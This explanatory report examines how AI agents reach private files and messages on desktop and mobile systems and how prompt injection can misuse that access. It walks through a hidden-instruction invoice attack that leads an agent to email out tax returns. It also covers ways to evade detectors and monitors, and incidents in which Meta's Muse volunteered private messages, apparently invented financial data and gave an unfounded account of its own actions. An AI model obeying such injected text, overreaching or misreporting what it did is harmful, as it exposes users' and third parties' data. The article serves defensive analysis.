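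In the November version, an app still could not specify which folders it needed. Users had to work that out from the developer's instructions, and Apple advised anyone unsure to contact the developer. The third test version partly fixed this with Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request particular sensitive folders. The prompt shows how many emails or messages the app could access, according to Levytam's *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* (2026). AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026) describes the count as a measure of what users could be exposing to AI services. A count in the tens of thousands should be more informative than the word "Mail", though it doesn't show which emails matter.

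macOS 27.3 has two indicators that remind people what they have allowed. It lists apps with Full Disk Access in the menu bar and displays a separate item when one app is controlling others, according to Viticci (2026) in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. A Terminal command can apparently turn off the second indicator.

Viticci thinks the changes may lead more people to use agents, because people who distrust Meta or OpenAI can now limit those companies' apps to certain folders. That seems right, as long as the agents still work when they get less access than they asked for. The new system has no read-only option. Tsai wants one as a user and as a developer, and an agent that only has to find a receipt doesn't need permission to delete it. Microsoft's containers can already make a folder read-only.

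Apple also made two less publicized changes in macOS 27. It moved the database that records each user's privacy choices to a location where apps with Full Disk Access cannot modify it. Previously, malicious software with Full Disk Access could have edited the database to grant itself other permissions. macOS 27 also protects the data folders of some apps that do not run in a sandbox, but only those on a list that Apple maintains. Tsai quotes someone who found that Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager that wasn't on the list.

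### How Siri reaches the same data

Apple's built-in agent does not go through any of this. Viticci writes that Siri AI has a reach comparable to Full Disk Access, but users never see the same warnings and Siri does not appear in the Full Disk Access list. Apple can reasonably reply that Mac owners already have to trust it not to steal their data, because it wrote both Siri and the system that runs it. That argument is less convincing for mistakes and prompt injection, because a hidden instruction in an email could mislead Apple's model too.

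Siri finds information in its index and acts in other apps mainly through App Intents. Developers use this framework to declare what their app can do, such as "send message" or "create note", and what information each action needs. When a user asks for something, Siri's model picks an action and fills in the details, and the app carries it out with its own code. If an app declares no action for deleting an account, Siri can't delete one through App Intents. This makes App Intents considerably more restrictive than letting an agent click anywhere on the screen.

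Developers can require confirmation or an unlocked device before an action runs. Apple leaves them much of the judgement about what needs confirming, and it has given little guidance for agents. In *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a question on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how to stop the model from carrying out irreversible actions on its own, whether developers could mark how risky an action was, and whether users could see a record of what Siri had done. An Apple engineer suggested asking in another forum. The question was of practical concern because Apple had already demonstrated its Passwords app changing a person's passwords for them.

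Apple's privacy promises for Siri requests handled off the device rely on the Private Cloud Compute design it published in 2024. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can decrypt it. This gives users a better reason to trust Apple's cloud than a privacy policy alone would, but it does not stop Siri from reading the wrong document.

### iPhones

An iPhone has no equivalent of Full Disk Access. iOS runs every app in a sandbox with its own storage, and an app cannot open another's files, even if the user would permit it. To give an agent a document, the user picks it in the Files window or shares it from another app. Similarly, an app can receive a few chosen photos or, if the user agrees, the whole library. Contacts and calendars have their own permissions.

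The iPhone also closes most of the other routes available on a Mac. Ordinary iPhone apps cannot read other apps' notifications or use accessibility features to read or operate other apps. They can record the screen outside their own windows only after the user starts a broadcast, and iOS shows an indicator while it runs. When Reuters tried the requests that had led Muse to Signal messages on Android, an iPhone blocked them. Bot Mutiny rightly cautions that this result applies to the setup tested and may not hold for every version.

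iOS also suspends most apps soon after the user leaves them. An installed agent can get around this by running in the cloud and using the phone only as a remote control, as Muse largely does with the accounts people connect to it. In that case the iPhone's sandbox protects the files on the phone but has no bearing on the mailbox that the user linked to the agent online.

The drawback of this separation is that only Siri can work across many apps on an iPhone. Competition law partly determines whether Apple must open the same features to rivals.

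### Android

Android also gives every app private storage that other apps cannot read. Documents, downloads and photos are kept in shared storage, where an app normally sees only its own files and those the user selects. A permission called "All files access" lets an app read most other files in shared storage, but not the private data of other apps. An agent with this permission could read a downloaded bank statement but not the database of a messaging app.

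Protection is weaker for two permissions that apply across apps. One is notification access, which lets an app read notifications from every other app, dismiss them and sometimes reply. Android's designers intended it for smartwatches and similar accessories. An app with this access needs no connection to the app that sent the message, and encryption does not help, because the phone has already decrypted the text in the notification. This is how Muse retrieved Signal messages in the Reuters tests. A user can prevent this for Signal alone by setting it to leave message text out of its notifications, or for all apps by switching off the agent's notification access.

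Accessibility access goes further by letting an app read what is displayed and then tap, type and swipe. As on the Mac, it exists for people who cannot easily see or touch the screen. Google has narrowed both permissions. Since Android 13, someone who installs an app from outside an app store has had to complete an extra step before enabling either one, and since Android 15, the system has kept most apps from reading notifications that contain one-time login codes. Neither change prevents an agent from Google's own store from reading ordinary chat messages once the user has granted it access.

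Gemini, Google's built-in agent, can reach personal data in several ways. When the user calls it up as the phone's default assistant, it can read the text on the screen or take a screenshot. Users can turn each of these on or off in Settings. Since July 2025, Gemini has been able to use the Phone, Messages and WhatsApp apps even for people who have stopped it from saving their Gemini activity. In February 2026, Google announced a test in which Gemini carries out whole tasks, such as booking a taxi, inside selected apps that run in a separate window on the phone. AppFunctions is Google's counterpart to App Intents.

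For many people, the largest store of data that Gemini can reach is on Google's servers. If a user connects Gemini to Gmail, Drive and Google Photos, it reads the copies there, and Android's file permissions don't apply.

### The Doubao phone

A phone's maker can give an agent control of the screen. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on the Nubia M153, a phone from the Chinese company ZTE. The assistant read the screen and tapped through apps as a person would. To tap, it used an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which is reserved for software signed by the phone's maker, so no agent from an app store could have done the same. ByteDance said the assistant worked only with the user's authorisation and did not store screen contents on its servers.

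Other companies resisted the assistant. Within days, users reported trouble signing in to WeChat, China's main messaging app, and ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate it. Shopping, payment and banking apps reportedly also obstructed the assistant. ByteDance then restricted it in financial apps and some games, and stopped people from using it to collect apps' rewards automatically.

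The user and the phone's maker had both agreed to the agent, but the apps' owners had not. They had good reason to resist, since automated tapping looks much like fraud and chats contain other people's messages. Resisting also benefited companies that earn money when people, rather than agents, look at their apps. Users cannot easily tell which motive a company has. Signal, which has no advertising, took a similar step in November 2026, when it began blocking screenshots by default to keep agents out of chats.

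Defences like these work only when an app controls the agent's access to the data. No app controls access to a PDF in Downloads, so only the operating system's permissions protect ordinary files.

### The platforms compared

The table covers agents that people install themselves, except in the first row, which describes agents that use Microsoft's agent accounts.

| Platform | Access before the user agrees to anything | Smallest practical grant | How to take access back |
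|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 test versions, with an agent account | Folders open to every account on the PC | All six known folders together | Choose "Never allow" on the agent's settings page |
| Windows 11, ordinary desktop program | Nearly everything the user can open | Depends on the developer, for example through Microsoft's containers | Usually, uninstall it |
| macOS 27.2 | Files outside the protected folders, unless the app runs in a sandbox | One file or ordinary folder; mail and messages only with Full Disk Access | Switch off each permission separately |
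| macOS 27.3 release candidate | Same as macOS 27.2 | One file or folder, including sensitive ones, or control of one app | Same, with menu bar reminders; earlier grants stay until removed |
| iPhone | The app's own files | One file or photo | Change the app's settings; disconnect online accounts separately |
| Android | The app's own files | One file or photo; notification access covers all apps unless the user excludes some | Switch off file, notification and accessibility access separately |

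## What private data have agents read without their users expecting it?

The best-documented cases of unexpected access involve Muse, Meta's installed agent. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

An agent's access is unauthorised if it gets past a limit set by the user or the operating system. It is authorised but unforeseen if the agent reaches something the user didn't realise their permission covered. A developer can repair a limit that failed, but a permission that works as designed will keep surprising people until someone narrows it or explains it better.

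### The columnist's text messages

Meta had released Muse for the Mac by 18 September. *Meta AI for Mac and Muse* (Tsai, 2026) quotes TechCrunch's Sarah Perez, who wrote that Muse could work with a user's files, messages, calendar, notes and mail in the Mac's own apps.

Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, was exchanging messages about the new iPhones with his podcast co-host, Stephen Robles. Moments later, Meta's Muse sent him a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column and offering to do the research. It also flagged a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten had not asked for any of this. He said he had never let Muse read his messages and remembered choosing not to, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*.

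Aten asked Muse how it knew, and Muse replied, "I saw the notification previews, not your message history." According to Terrence O'Brien of The Verge, whom Tsai also quotes, Aten got no good answer when he asked how it was getting the previews. Muse's reply is poor evidence both that it saw the previews and that it did not read his message history. A language model generates explanations of its own behaviour the same way it generates any other text, and unless the surrounding program gives it a record of what the agent did, it can only offer a plausible explanation.

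Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, replied that users must turn on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector, and that Muse "can't read your Messages unless you do this". Aten said he had not enabled Full Disk Access, according to Reuters' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* (2026). The two accounts conflict over which settings were on in Aten's Mac that September.

Manton Reece, who develops the blogging app Micro.blog, tried to check whether Meta's version of events was technically sound. In *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026), he describes adding code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox, to try to read the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt because the app lacked Full Disk Access. He then tried to make the app control Terminal and use any Full Disk Access that Terminal had, but macOS displayed a prompt asking him to confirm.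 Reece thinks Aten would have noticed that prompt. He is "pretty confident" that Muse doesn't read the database without permission, but he concedes that it is very hard to work out afterwards what went wrong.

His test is persuasive about the database, though he ran it on only one Mac. It does not cover the screen. If Aten had allowed Muse to record the screen or use accessibility features, Muse could have read the conversation in the Messages window. That window also shows a line from each recent chat, so one screenshot could have captured the editor's reminder. A screenshot can also catch a notification banner. If one did, the answer about previews, which Reece calls a hallucination, would have been partly right by luck. Nobody has shown that any of this happened on Aten's Mac. But Stone's "can't" is too strong if he meant every route, because testers later got Muse to read another messaging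 app's texts on a Mac in exactly this way.

Aten may instead have turned on Full Disk Access and the connector during setup and forgotten. Under either explanation, he would have authorised the access without foreseeing it. Unauthorised access would require a flaw in macOS or a trick that Reece did not think of, and Reece found no sign of either. A log of the kind Sharma and Shah propose could have settled the argument.

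Some coverage, such as AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026), went much further and accused Muse of stealing past and present messages and uploading them to Meta's cloud, even when users had told it not to. The notification Aten described shows only that Muse had the contents of a few recent messages, not that it had copied his message history.

### Signal messages on Android and the Mac

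The second case is stronger because people reproduced it. For *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. One employee, using Muse on her personal phone, had received a reminder to answer a message from her sister on Signal, which encrypts messages end to end so that only the devices in a conversation can decrypt them. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote. A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

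Reuters gave a description of this post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies AI's effects on society, and worked with them to reproduce the access. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different systems:

| Device | Permission Muse used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | Access to notifications | Muse retrieved the message text |
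| Mac | Accessibility and screenshots | Muse retrieved the message text |
| iPhone | None available | The request failed |

*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of the Reuters investigation, includes the iPhone result. On the other two devices, Muse used permissions it had obtained during setup rather than its Connector tool, where users choose which apps to link.

In these tests, Muse read Signal messages after the device had decrypted them for its owner. It did not break Signal's encryption, as Bot Mutiny points out. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* (Smalley, 2026) refers to reports that Muse "broke into" Signal conversations, a phrase that wrongly suggests the encryption failed.

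Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp, so its staff were not neutral testers. But anyone with Muse and an Android phone can check their result, and Meta defended the permissions instead of denying the access. A more important limitation is that the testers asked Muse to fetch the messages. Their tests confirm that Muse could get the text, but they don't explain why it raised the subject with the employee, who had asked for nothing.

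Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. In a fuller reply, reported in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026), Meta said that Android users must opt in to notification access, which is available to apps in general. It also said that Mac users must allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm the choice again in the settings.

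Meta's description of the Android permission seems to conflict with the employee's account that it was on by default. Meta is probably right about the public version, since Android normally requires users to turn on notification access in the system settings. But Meta also said that employees have different versions of Muse, so the employee may have described his own phone correctly. Users can also misunderstand the request. Most apps that ask for notification permission use it to send notifications, so a user hurrying through setup could easily miss that Muse is asking to read those from every other app.

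Muse retrieved the messages on both an Android phone and a Mac through ordinary features of those systems, and it could presumably do the same for anyone who had granted the same permissions. "Isolated incidents" is therefore a poor description of the access, though it may be a fair one of the unprompted reminders, since nobody outside Meta knows how common they are.

Under Android's and macOS's rules, that access was authorised if the user switched on the permissions, but Meta's design makes it harder to foresee. Meta has assured users that they have full control over which apps they connect, so a person who never connected Signal would reasonably conclude that Muse could not see it. Meta could remove much of the surprise without help from Apple or Google by making Muse ignore text from apps the user has not connected.

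### Bank balances that may be invented

Other internal posts raised the possibility that Muse was passing one person's data to another. An employee who used Muse to check the weather and tides for fishing received an extra message listing bank balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared the figures belonged to someone else. Colleagues reported messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered. A conversation about picking up a coffee table led to a warning of a "possible cross-account context leak".

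If the data were real, this would be the most serious of the incidents. The owner of the bank accounts would not have agreed to anything that allowed it, and no setting on their phone could have prevented it. Meta says it runs each person's agent in a separate virtual machine in the cloud, so its main safeguard would also have failed.

A member of Meta's Superintelligence team gave colleagues a less alarming explanation. Muse has built-in prompts that push it to engage users between sessions, and it appeared to be making up messages in response. These tended to be about "the most uncomfortable topics", such as finances and security. The explanation is plausible, because a model that must start a conversation and has nothing to report may well invent something, and it can generate exact dollar amounts as easily as round ones. This would be a weakness of agents that start tasks by themselves,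 since a chatbot that waits for a question doesn't have to find something to say.

Roberts said that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already addressed them. His statement does not account for the rest. Ma's article describes the random messages as "confirmed" hallucinations, but Reuters, which had seen the posts, could not establish whether the bank balances were invented or belonged to other people. Meta runs the service, so it is better placed to check than any outsider.

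The Signal reminder and the bank balances should be treated as different kinds of evidence, because testers traced a working route to Signal messages, but no one has traced one to the bank accounts or shown that the accounts exist.

### ChatGPT's list of local files

In July 2026, an update to ChatGPT's Mac app rearranged one user's chats and projects. When the user asked where the missing projects were, the app gave an exact location on the Mac's disk. The user had not given the app Full Disk Access, and concluded that it was bypassing Apple's protections and indexing files, including hidden ones. The user posted a warning on Reddit, which *ChatGPT’s Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List* (Sohail, 2026) reported.

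Other Reddit users disagreed. One explained that any Mac app outside a sandbox can see where a user's profile is and what many of its folders contain. Another said the update had replaced the old chat app with an agent that runs commands on the computer, including the standard one for listing a folder's contents. According to Sohail's description of OpenAI's risk statement for the app, the agent can read and edit files in its workspace and ask for more access when it needs it. Sohail reports no response from OpenAI to the complaint.

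The critics are probably right. Their explanation matches how macOS treats ordinary apps, and the complaint describes file names and locations but includes no evidence that ChatGPT opened a protected document. One Reddit thread is also far weaker evidence than the Reuters tests.

Still, the user's surprise was understandable. In the Muse cases, the dispute is about permissions that people may have granted without understanding them. Here macOS may not have asked for permission, so installing the app may have been enough to give it access. That is more worrying with an agent whose model runs on a company's servers than it was when most apps had no reason to look through people's files. Even a file name, such as "divorce settlement draft", can reveal something private.

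The update also meant that someone who had installed ChatGPT to hold conversations now had a program that could run commands, under the same name and with whatever access macOS had already given it.

### Built-in agents

The reports on Muse, ChatGPT and Signal describe no comparable incident in which a built-in agent (Siri AI, Gemini or Copilot) revealed something its user believed it could not access. This is weak evidence that built-in agents are safer, because Siri AI is only a few months old and Copilot's broader access to local files has not yet arrived. People also expect Siri to have access to their messages, so they have less reason to be startled when it uses them.

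Muse attracted attention largely because it volunteered the information it had. An agent that reads just as much but responds only when asked would give its user fewer clues. Outside experts also struggle to tell what agents do with private data. In *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, a post of 20 November, Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker (2026), writes that Signal's developers spent months on forensic investigations of Android and iOS to learn what happens when the built-in assistants access an app's data, because Apple and Google document it so poorly.

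### Whittaker's case against system-level agents

Whittaker's objection does not depend on any particular incident. She called agents an "existential threat" to secure messaging in November 2025, ten months before Muse existed (Nolan, 2025, *AI agents are an ‘existential threat’ to secure messaging*).

She starts from the fact that every app depends on its operating system. Signal can encrypt a message between two phones, and outside experts can confirm this by inspecting its code. But the phone must then display the message, and Signal relies on the system to keep other software away from it. An agent has to read messages, use passwords and act in several apps at once. Building one into the system therefore means "collapsing the isolation" that end-to-end encryption needs, as CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant* puts it.

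Once an agent has captured a chat, the text may go into a database on the phone or to a remote server, and Signal controls neither. Whittaker argues that protected cloud computing, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, does not solve this. It may keep the data private, she says, but the company that makes the operating system still decides how far that guarantee extends.

CyberInsider supports the argument with a case that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uncovered. Someone running Clawdbot, an agent since renamed OpenClaw, had left the credentials for linking a device to a Signal account in a control panel that anyone on the internet could open. The exposure was the fault of the person who configured the installed agent, not the result of an operating system weakening the separation between apps. The case therefore supports a narrower point, that giving an agent access to a secure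 app creates another place from which the app's messages can leak.

Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to document how their agents handle data and to give developers a simple way to block AI access to their apps' screens, files and notifications. She also wants tools that stop installed agents such as Muse from using accessibility settings as a "skeleton key". She says Google and Apple are discussing the problem with Signal. Apple did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment on the post, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment.

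Signal blocks all screenshots by default on iOS 27, and on Android it blocks them when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. It cannot yet do the same on the Mac, where users have to exclude Signal in Siri's settings themselves, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). Whittaker admits that blocking screenshots leaves other routes open, such as files already on the device. Notifications, which Muse used on Android, are another route.

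The obvious reply to Whittaker is that users granted the permission, as Meta said about Muse. This is a strong argument, because people are entitled to read the messages on their own phones, and someone who wants help keeping up with them, perhaps because they find a screen hard to use, may sensibly accept the risk. An opt-out controlled by developers would let Signal overrule that choice. Less scrupulous companies could also use it to keep rival agents out, which is already the suspected motive of those whose apps resisted the Doubao assistant in China. Signal's own block avoids this problem because users can turn it off.

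But the reply works only if users understood the permissions, and the Muse cases give reason to doubt that they did. It also doesn't answer Whittaker's point about everyone else in a conversation. The employee's sister wrote to one person on Signal and agreed to nothing with Meta. Recipients have always been able to show a message to someone else, as defenders of agents could point out, but a person who does that has decided to share it. With an agent, neither the sender nor the recipient may know that the message was shared, and a Signal user who blocks every assistant on their own phone is still exposed if a friend has not.

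## How can a malicious document misuse an agent's file access, and what limits the harm?

Muse surprised its users without anyone attacking it. But an outsider can deliberately exploit an agent's file access through prompt injection, which works without breaking any of the permissions described so far.

### An invoice with hidden instructions

Suppose a freelance designer asks an agent to open an invoice in the Downloads folder and report the amount due. The agent can also read a folder of tax returns and send email. The invoice came from a stranger, who added a paragraph in white text on a white background. The designer can't see the paragraph, but the agent extracts all the text in the file, so the paragraph reaches the model along with the amount.

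The hidden paragraph contains an instruction to email the tax returns to an address that the stranger controls, worded as a normal step in handling the invoice. The model cannot reliably tell this text from the designer's request, so it may treat the paragraph as part of the job. If so, it outputs a request to open the tax folder, then another to email the returns. The surrounding program carries out both because the designer has allowed the agent to open that folder and send email. The agent may still report the correct amount due, so the designer has no reason to check what else it did.

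An always-on agent might not need the designer's request. If it processes every invoice that arrives by email, the stranger only has to send one. Memory makes this worse. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) warns that an agent's memory can carry an attacker's text from one session to the next. A note the agent saved on Monday could affect what it does on Friday, even after the designer has deleted the invoice.

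### Untrusted content, private data and a way out

An attacker can steal the tax returns only if the agent reads text that an outsider could have written, has access to private files, and can send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An agent that can send email but cannot open the tax folder, for example, cannot leak the returns.

Turning off an agent's email is not enough to stop leaks, because the agent can also leak data by loading a web address that contains it or by editing a shared document. OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts such connections. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, in how ChatGPT previewed web code. An attacker could use crafted content to exploit the flaw and extract chat data despite the restrictions.

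Running the model on the device does not stop data from leaving the computer either. A local model reads the same hidden paragraph, and if it follows the instruction, the agent sends the email just as it would with a cloud model. The agent can also delete a folder without a network connection.

An attacker needs less to destroy files than to steal them. To wipe or scramble files, the attacker needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to change those files. Blocking all internet access would not protect files in a folder the agent is allowed to change.

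### Attacks and mistakes

Microsoft warns on a support page that models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs". It also warns that malicious content in a document or in part of an app's window "can override agent instructions", which could lead the agent to send out data or install malware. Microsoft recommends that people understand these risks before they turn the feature on. Microsoft is candid about the risks, but it leaves home users to judge a problem that security researchers have not solved.

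An agent can misread a request and delete the wrong folder without any outsider being involved. A backup can repair most mistakes of this kind, but it can't undo the disclosure of tax returns sent by email.

An agent also needs to resist attacks more reliably than it avoids ordinary mistakes. Mishandling one file in a hundred may be tolerable if the mistakes are random, because most will be harmless. But an attacker chooses the most damaging outcome and can keep rewording the hidden text until it works, so a failure rate of one in a hundred is poor protection against someone who can send a hundred invoices.

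### How often attacks succeed

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements from 2026 for agents that work with files. They simulated more than 50 systems across 14 domains, including Gmail, Windows, macOS and a general file system. An automated attacker then looked for ways to make an agent do something harmful while it carried out a legitimate task.

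The attacker had up to ten attempts at each goal against one agent, built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues selected attacks that had worked and replayed them against eight other combinations of agent and model. They counted an attack as successful only if a program found the harmful result, such as private data in the attacker's account, in the simulated system.

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded: file system | Attacks that succeeded: Windows | Attacks that succeeded: macOS | Ordinary file-system tasks completed |
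|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 10.6% | 26.7% | 85.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 44.3% | 13.0% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 32.8% | 14.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 17.6% | 7.7% | 20.4% | 78.6% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 13.9% | 34.6% | 87.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 6.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 52.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 20.0% | 9.6% | 26.7% | 78.6% |
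| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.1% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 57.6% |

OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 resisted the file-system attacks best, but it also completed the fewest ordinary file-system tasks. An agent that often fails at ordinary tasks will often fail to carry out an attacker's instructions too. This probably explains why no attacks succeeded against DeepSeek on macOS, where it completed only 33.1% of ordinary tasks. The same result is much more impressive for GPT-5.5, which completed 91.7%.

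The program around the model also affects how often attacks succeed. With GPT-5.2, attacks on the file system succeeded 44.3% of the time in OpenAI's framework and 20.0% in OpenClaw, while the share of ordinary tasks completed was only 1.4 percentage points lower in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues also found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's frameworks often carried out a harmful step and refused only afterwards, too late to prevent the harm. They suspect that these frameworks request several steps at once, which leaves the model little chance to consider the result of each.

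GPT-OSS-120B is especially relevant to local processing because anyone can download it and run it on a sufficiently powerful machine. On Windows, attacks succeeded against it at a higher rate than against any other model, although it was far from the most capable. A result from one model isn't conclusive, but it gives no reason to think that local models resist injection better.

These percentages include attacks through connectors and skills (packages of instructions that people install to extend an agent), so they do not measure the chance that a malicious PDF will work. Across all domains, attacks on GPT-5.4 through skills succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 22.2% for attacks through content such as emails and files. The three operating-system columns use different tasks, so the low Windows figures do not show that Windows is safer than macOS.

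The way Chen and colleagues chose the attacks could bias the results in either direction. They kept attacks that had already worked on one OpenAI agent, which probably raises the attack success rates for similar agents. But they did not adapt those attacks to the other agents, as a determined criminal would. The models date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The study did not test Copilot or Siri AI. It does establish that an agent's refusal of an openly harmful request proves little about whether it will resist an attack. Almost all the agents refused the same harmful goals when Chen and colleagues asked for them openly.

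### Malware that borrows an agent's access

A 2026 flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app exposed private data by a different route. *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* (Loupia, 2026) reports that malware already on a Mac could take control of the app, read the user's past conversations and use browser sessions. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 25 September, a week before Apple's notice about Full Disk Access.

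This attack required a malicious program on the Mac rather than a document, so it was not prompt injection. Malware normally has to obtain its own access to protected data, but if it controls an agent, it may be able to use whatever access the user has given that agent. Agents with broader access are therefore more attractive targets.

### Separate accounts and containers

An agent account or a container limits how far an attack can spread. For example, a paragraph hidden in a document cannot make an agent in a Windows agent account open the browser's saved passwords. Microsoft Execution Containers can also block network addresses that the task does not need.

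Neither protects a folder that the agent is allowed to read. The operating system checks which program is requesting a file and whether it has permission, but has no record of why the model requested it. A request for the tax returns looks the same whether the designer or the invoice prompted it. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a network filter that inspects where data is going but cannot recognise a malicious database command inside it.

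Isolation helps less when a permission covers more files. On Windows, permission to open a malicious invoice in Downloads also covers tax returns in Documents. On a Mac, a designer who has given the agent access only to Downloads would see a second prompt, for access to Documents, with no obvious connection to the invoice. That prompt might be the only visible sign of the attack.

Isolation is also weaker if the agent enforces it on itself. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, including one that Nvidia designed to run inside a protective container. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's input. They also checked file access with the same privileges they used to process incoming text, so the checks were not protected from the rest of the agent, which they were supposed to supervise.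 Pirch and colleagues think that established operating-system techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but that some agent capabilities are insecure by design.

### Filters that use a model

Another approach is to find the hidden paragraph before it does harm. A detector, usually a second model, scans incoming text and flags or removes anything that looks like an injected instruction. Other methods help the main model distinguish instructions from data. One, called spotlighting, marks the passages that came from outside, and another repeats the user's request after the contents of the file.

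These methods are easy to add and stop crude attacks, but a detector relies on an attack's wording, which the attacker can change. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks adapted to the defence got past twelve published defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests. Those tests mostly measured how well the defences resisted attackers who did not know about them.

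Filters can also interfere with legitimate work. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared several defences using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, while the agent was under attack. The agent completed 60.9% of the user's tasks without a defence, but only 32.0% with a detector. It completed 66.2% with spotlighting and 69.9% when the request was repeated, presumably because both kept the agent on its task. These figures don't measure how many attacks got through.

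The same paper found a fault in one of the test's tasks, which resembles the invoice example. A user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attack text has overwritten the payment details, so no agent could complete the task honestly. The fault lowers every method's score and does not explain why the detector did so much worse than the others.

A model used to approve actions, rather than to scan text, may also be misled. In their experiments on coding agents, Li and colleagues found that a model acting as a permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. An attacker who has misled the agent may be able to use that text to mislead the monitor. They conclude that an effective check has to be outside the model, where nothing in a document can change it.

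### Asking the user

A confirmation prompt could stop the invoice attack. The designer, who had asked for an amount, would be alarmed to see a request to email seven tax returns to an unknown address. The prompt has to show the real recipient and attachments, and the program has to generate it without relying on the model's description of its actions.

Approval works less well when the harmful action resembles the requested one. If the designer had asked the agent to email the invoice to an accountant, they would expect a prompt to send an email and could easily miss a slightly altered address, especially after seeing many prompts.

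Approval must also come from the user directly. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated attacks, the attacker planted a fake email thread in which the user seemed to have agreed to share confidential data. The agent took this as consent and sent the data. An always-on agent that relies on messages to work out what its user wants is especially exposed to this attack.

### Permissions for a single task

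Applying least privilege to each task means giving the agent only the permissions that task requires. The designer's request requires access to one file and no access to email. With only those permissions, the agent could still read the hidden paragraph and try to obey it, but it could not carry out the instructions.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested a simple version called Tool Filter. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and removes every tool that the task does not seem to need. In the paper's test, this cut successful injections from 152 to 20. The timing matters because the hidden paragraph could influence the choice of tools if the model made it after opening the invoice.

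Tool Filter fails when the attack uses a tool that the task needs. An agent that must email the accountant keeps its email tool, which the attacker can then try to use. A tighter design would also fix the recipient and the folder in advance. *PACE* (2026) proposes tying what an agent may do to where its data came from, which moves towards information-flow control.

Per-task permissions suit tasks with a clear beginning and end, but they are much harder to apply to an always-on agent with a job such as "keep my paperwork in order", because almost any file or tool might be relevant. Developers could divide such a job into small tasks, each with its own permissions, but the software would have to decide where one task ends and the next begins. A user who grants standing access instead loses most of the protection.

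### Information-flow control

Information-flow control labels data and keeps the labels attached as the data moves through the agent. Before each action, a program outside the model checks the labels without trying to detect whether a document contains an attack.

Costa and colleagues label data by whether it is trusted, meaning that no outsider could have written or altered it, and by whether it is public or private. When the model reads several pieces of data, its next output takes the stricter label of each kind, because nobody can tell which piece influenced the output.

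| Data | Trusted or untrusted | Public or private |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's request | Trusted | Public |
| The downloaded invoice | Untrusted | Private |
| The tax returns | Trusted | Private |
| Anything the model produces after reading all three | Untrusted | Private |

Costa and colleagues write this combination with the symbol ⊔. For the invoice and the tax returns, (untrusted, private) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private). In a more detailed version, the privacy label lists the people who may read the data, and combining two items leaves only the people on both lists. If the designer and the accountant may read the tax returns, and the designer and the supplier may read the invoice, then only the designer may read a summary of both.

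The program applies two rules:

- An agent may take a consequential action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, only if the decision to take it rests entirely on trusted data.
- An agent may send data to someone only if everyone who would receive it is allowed to read it.

In the invoice attack, the model reads the hidden paragraph and tries to email the tax returns to the stranger. Because the model has read the invoice, its decision is labeled "untrusted", and the rule on consequential actions blocks the email. The rule on recipients would also block it, because the stranger is not allowed to read the tax returns. Rewording the paragraph would not help the attacker, because the program does not check the wording.

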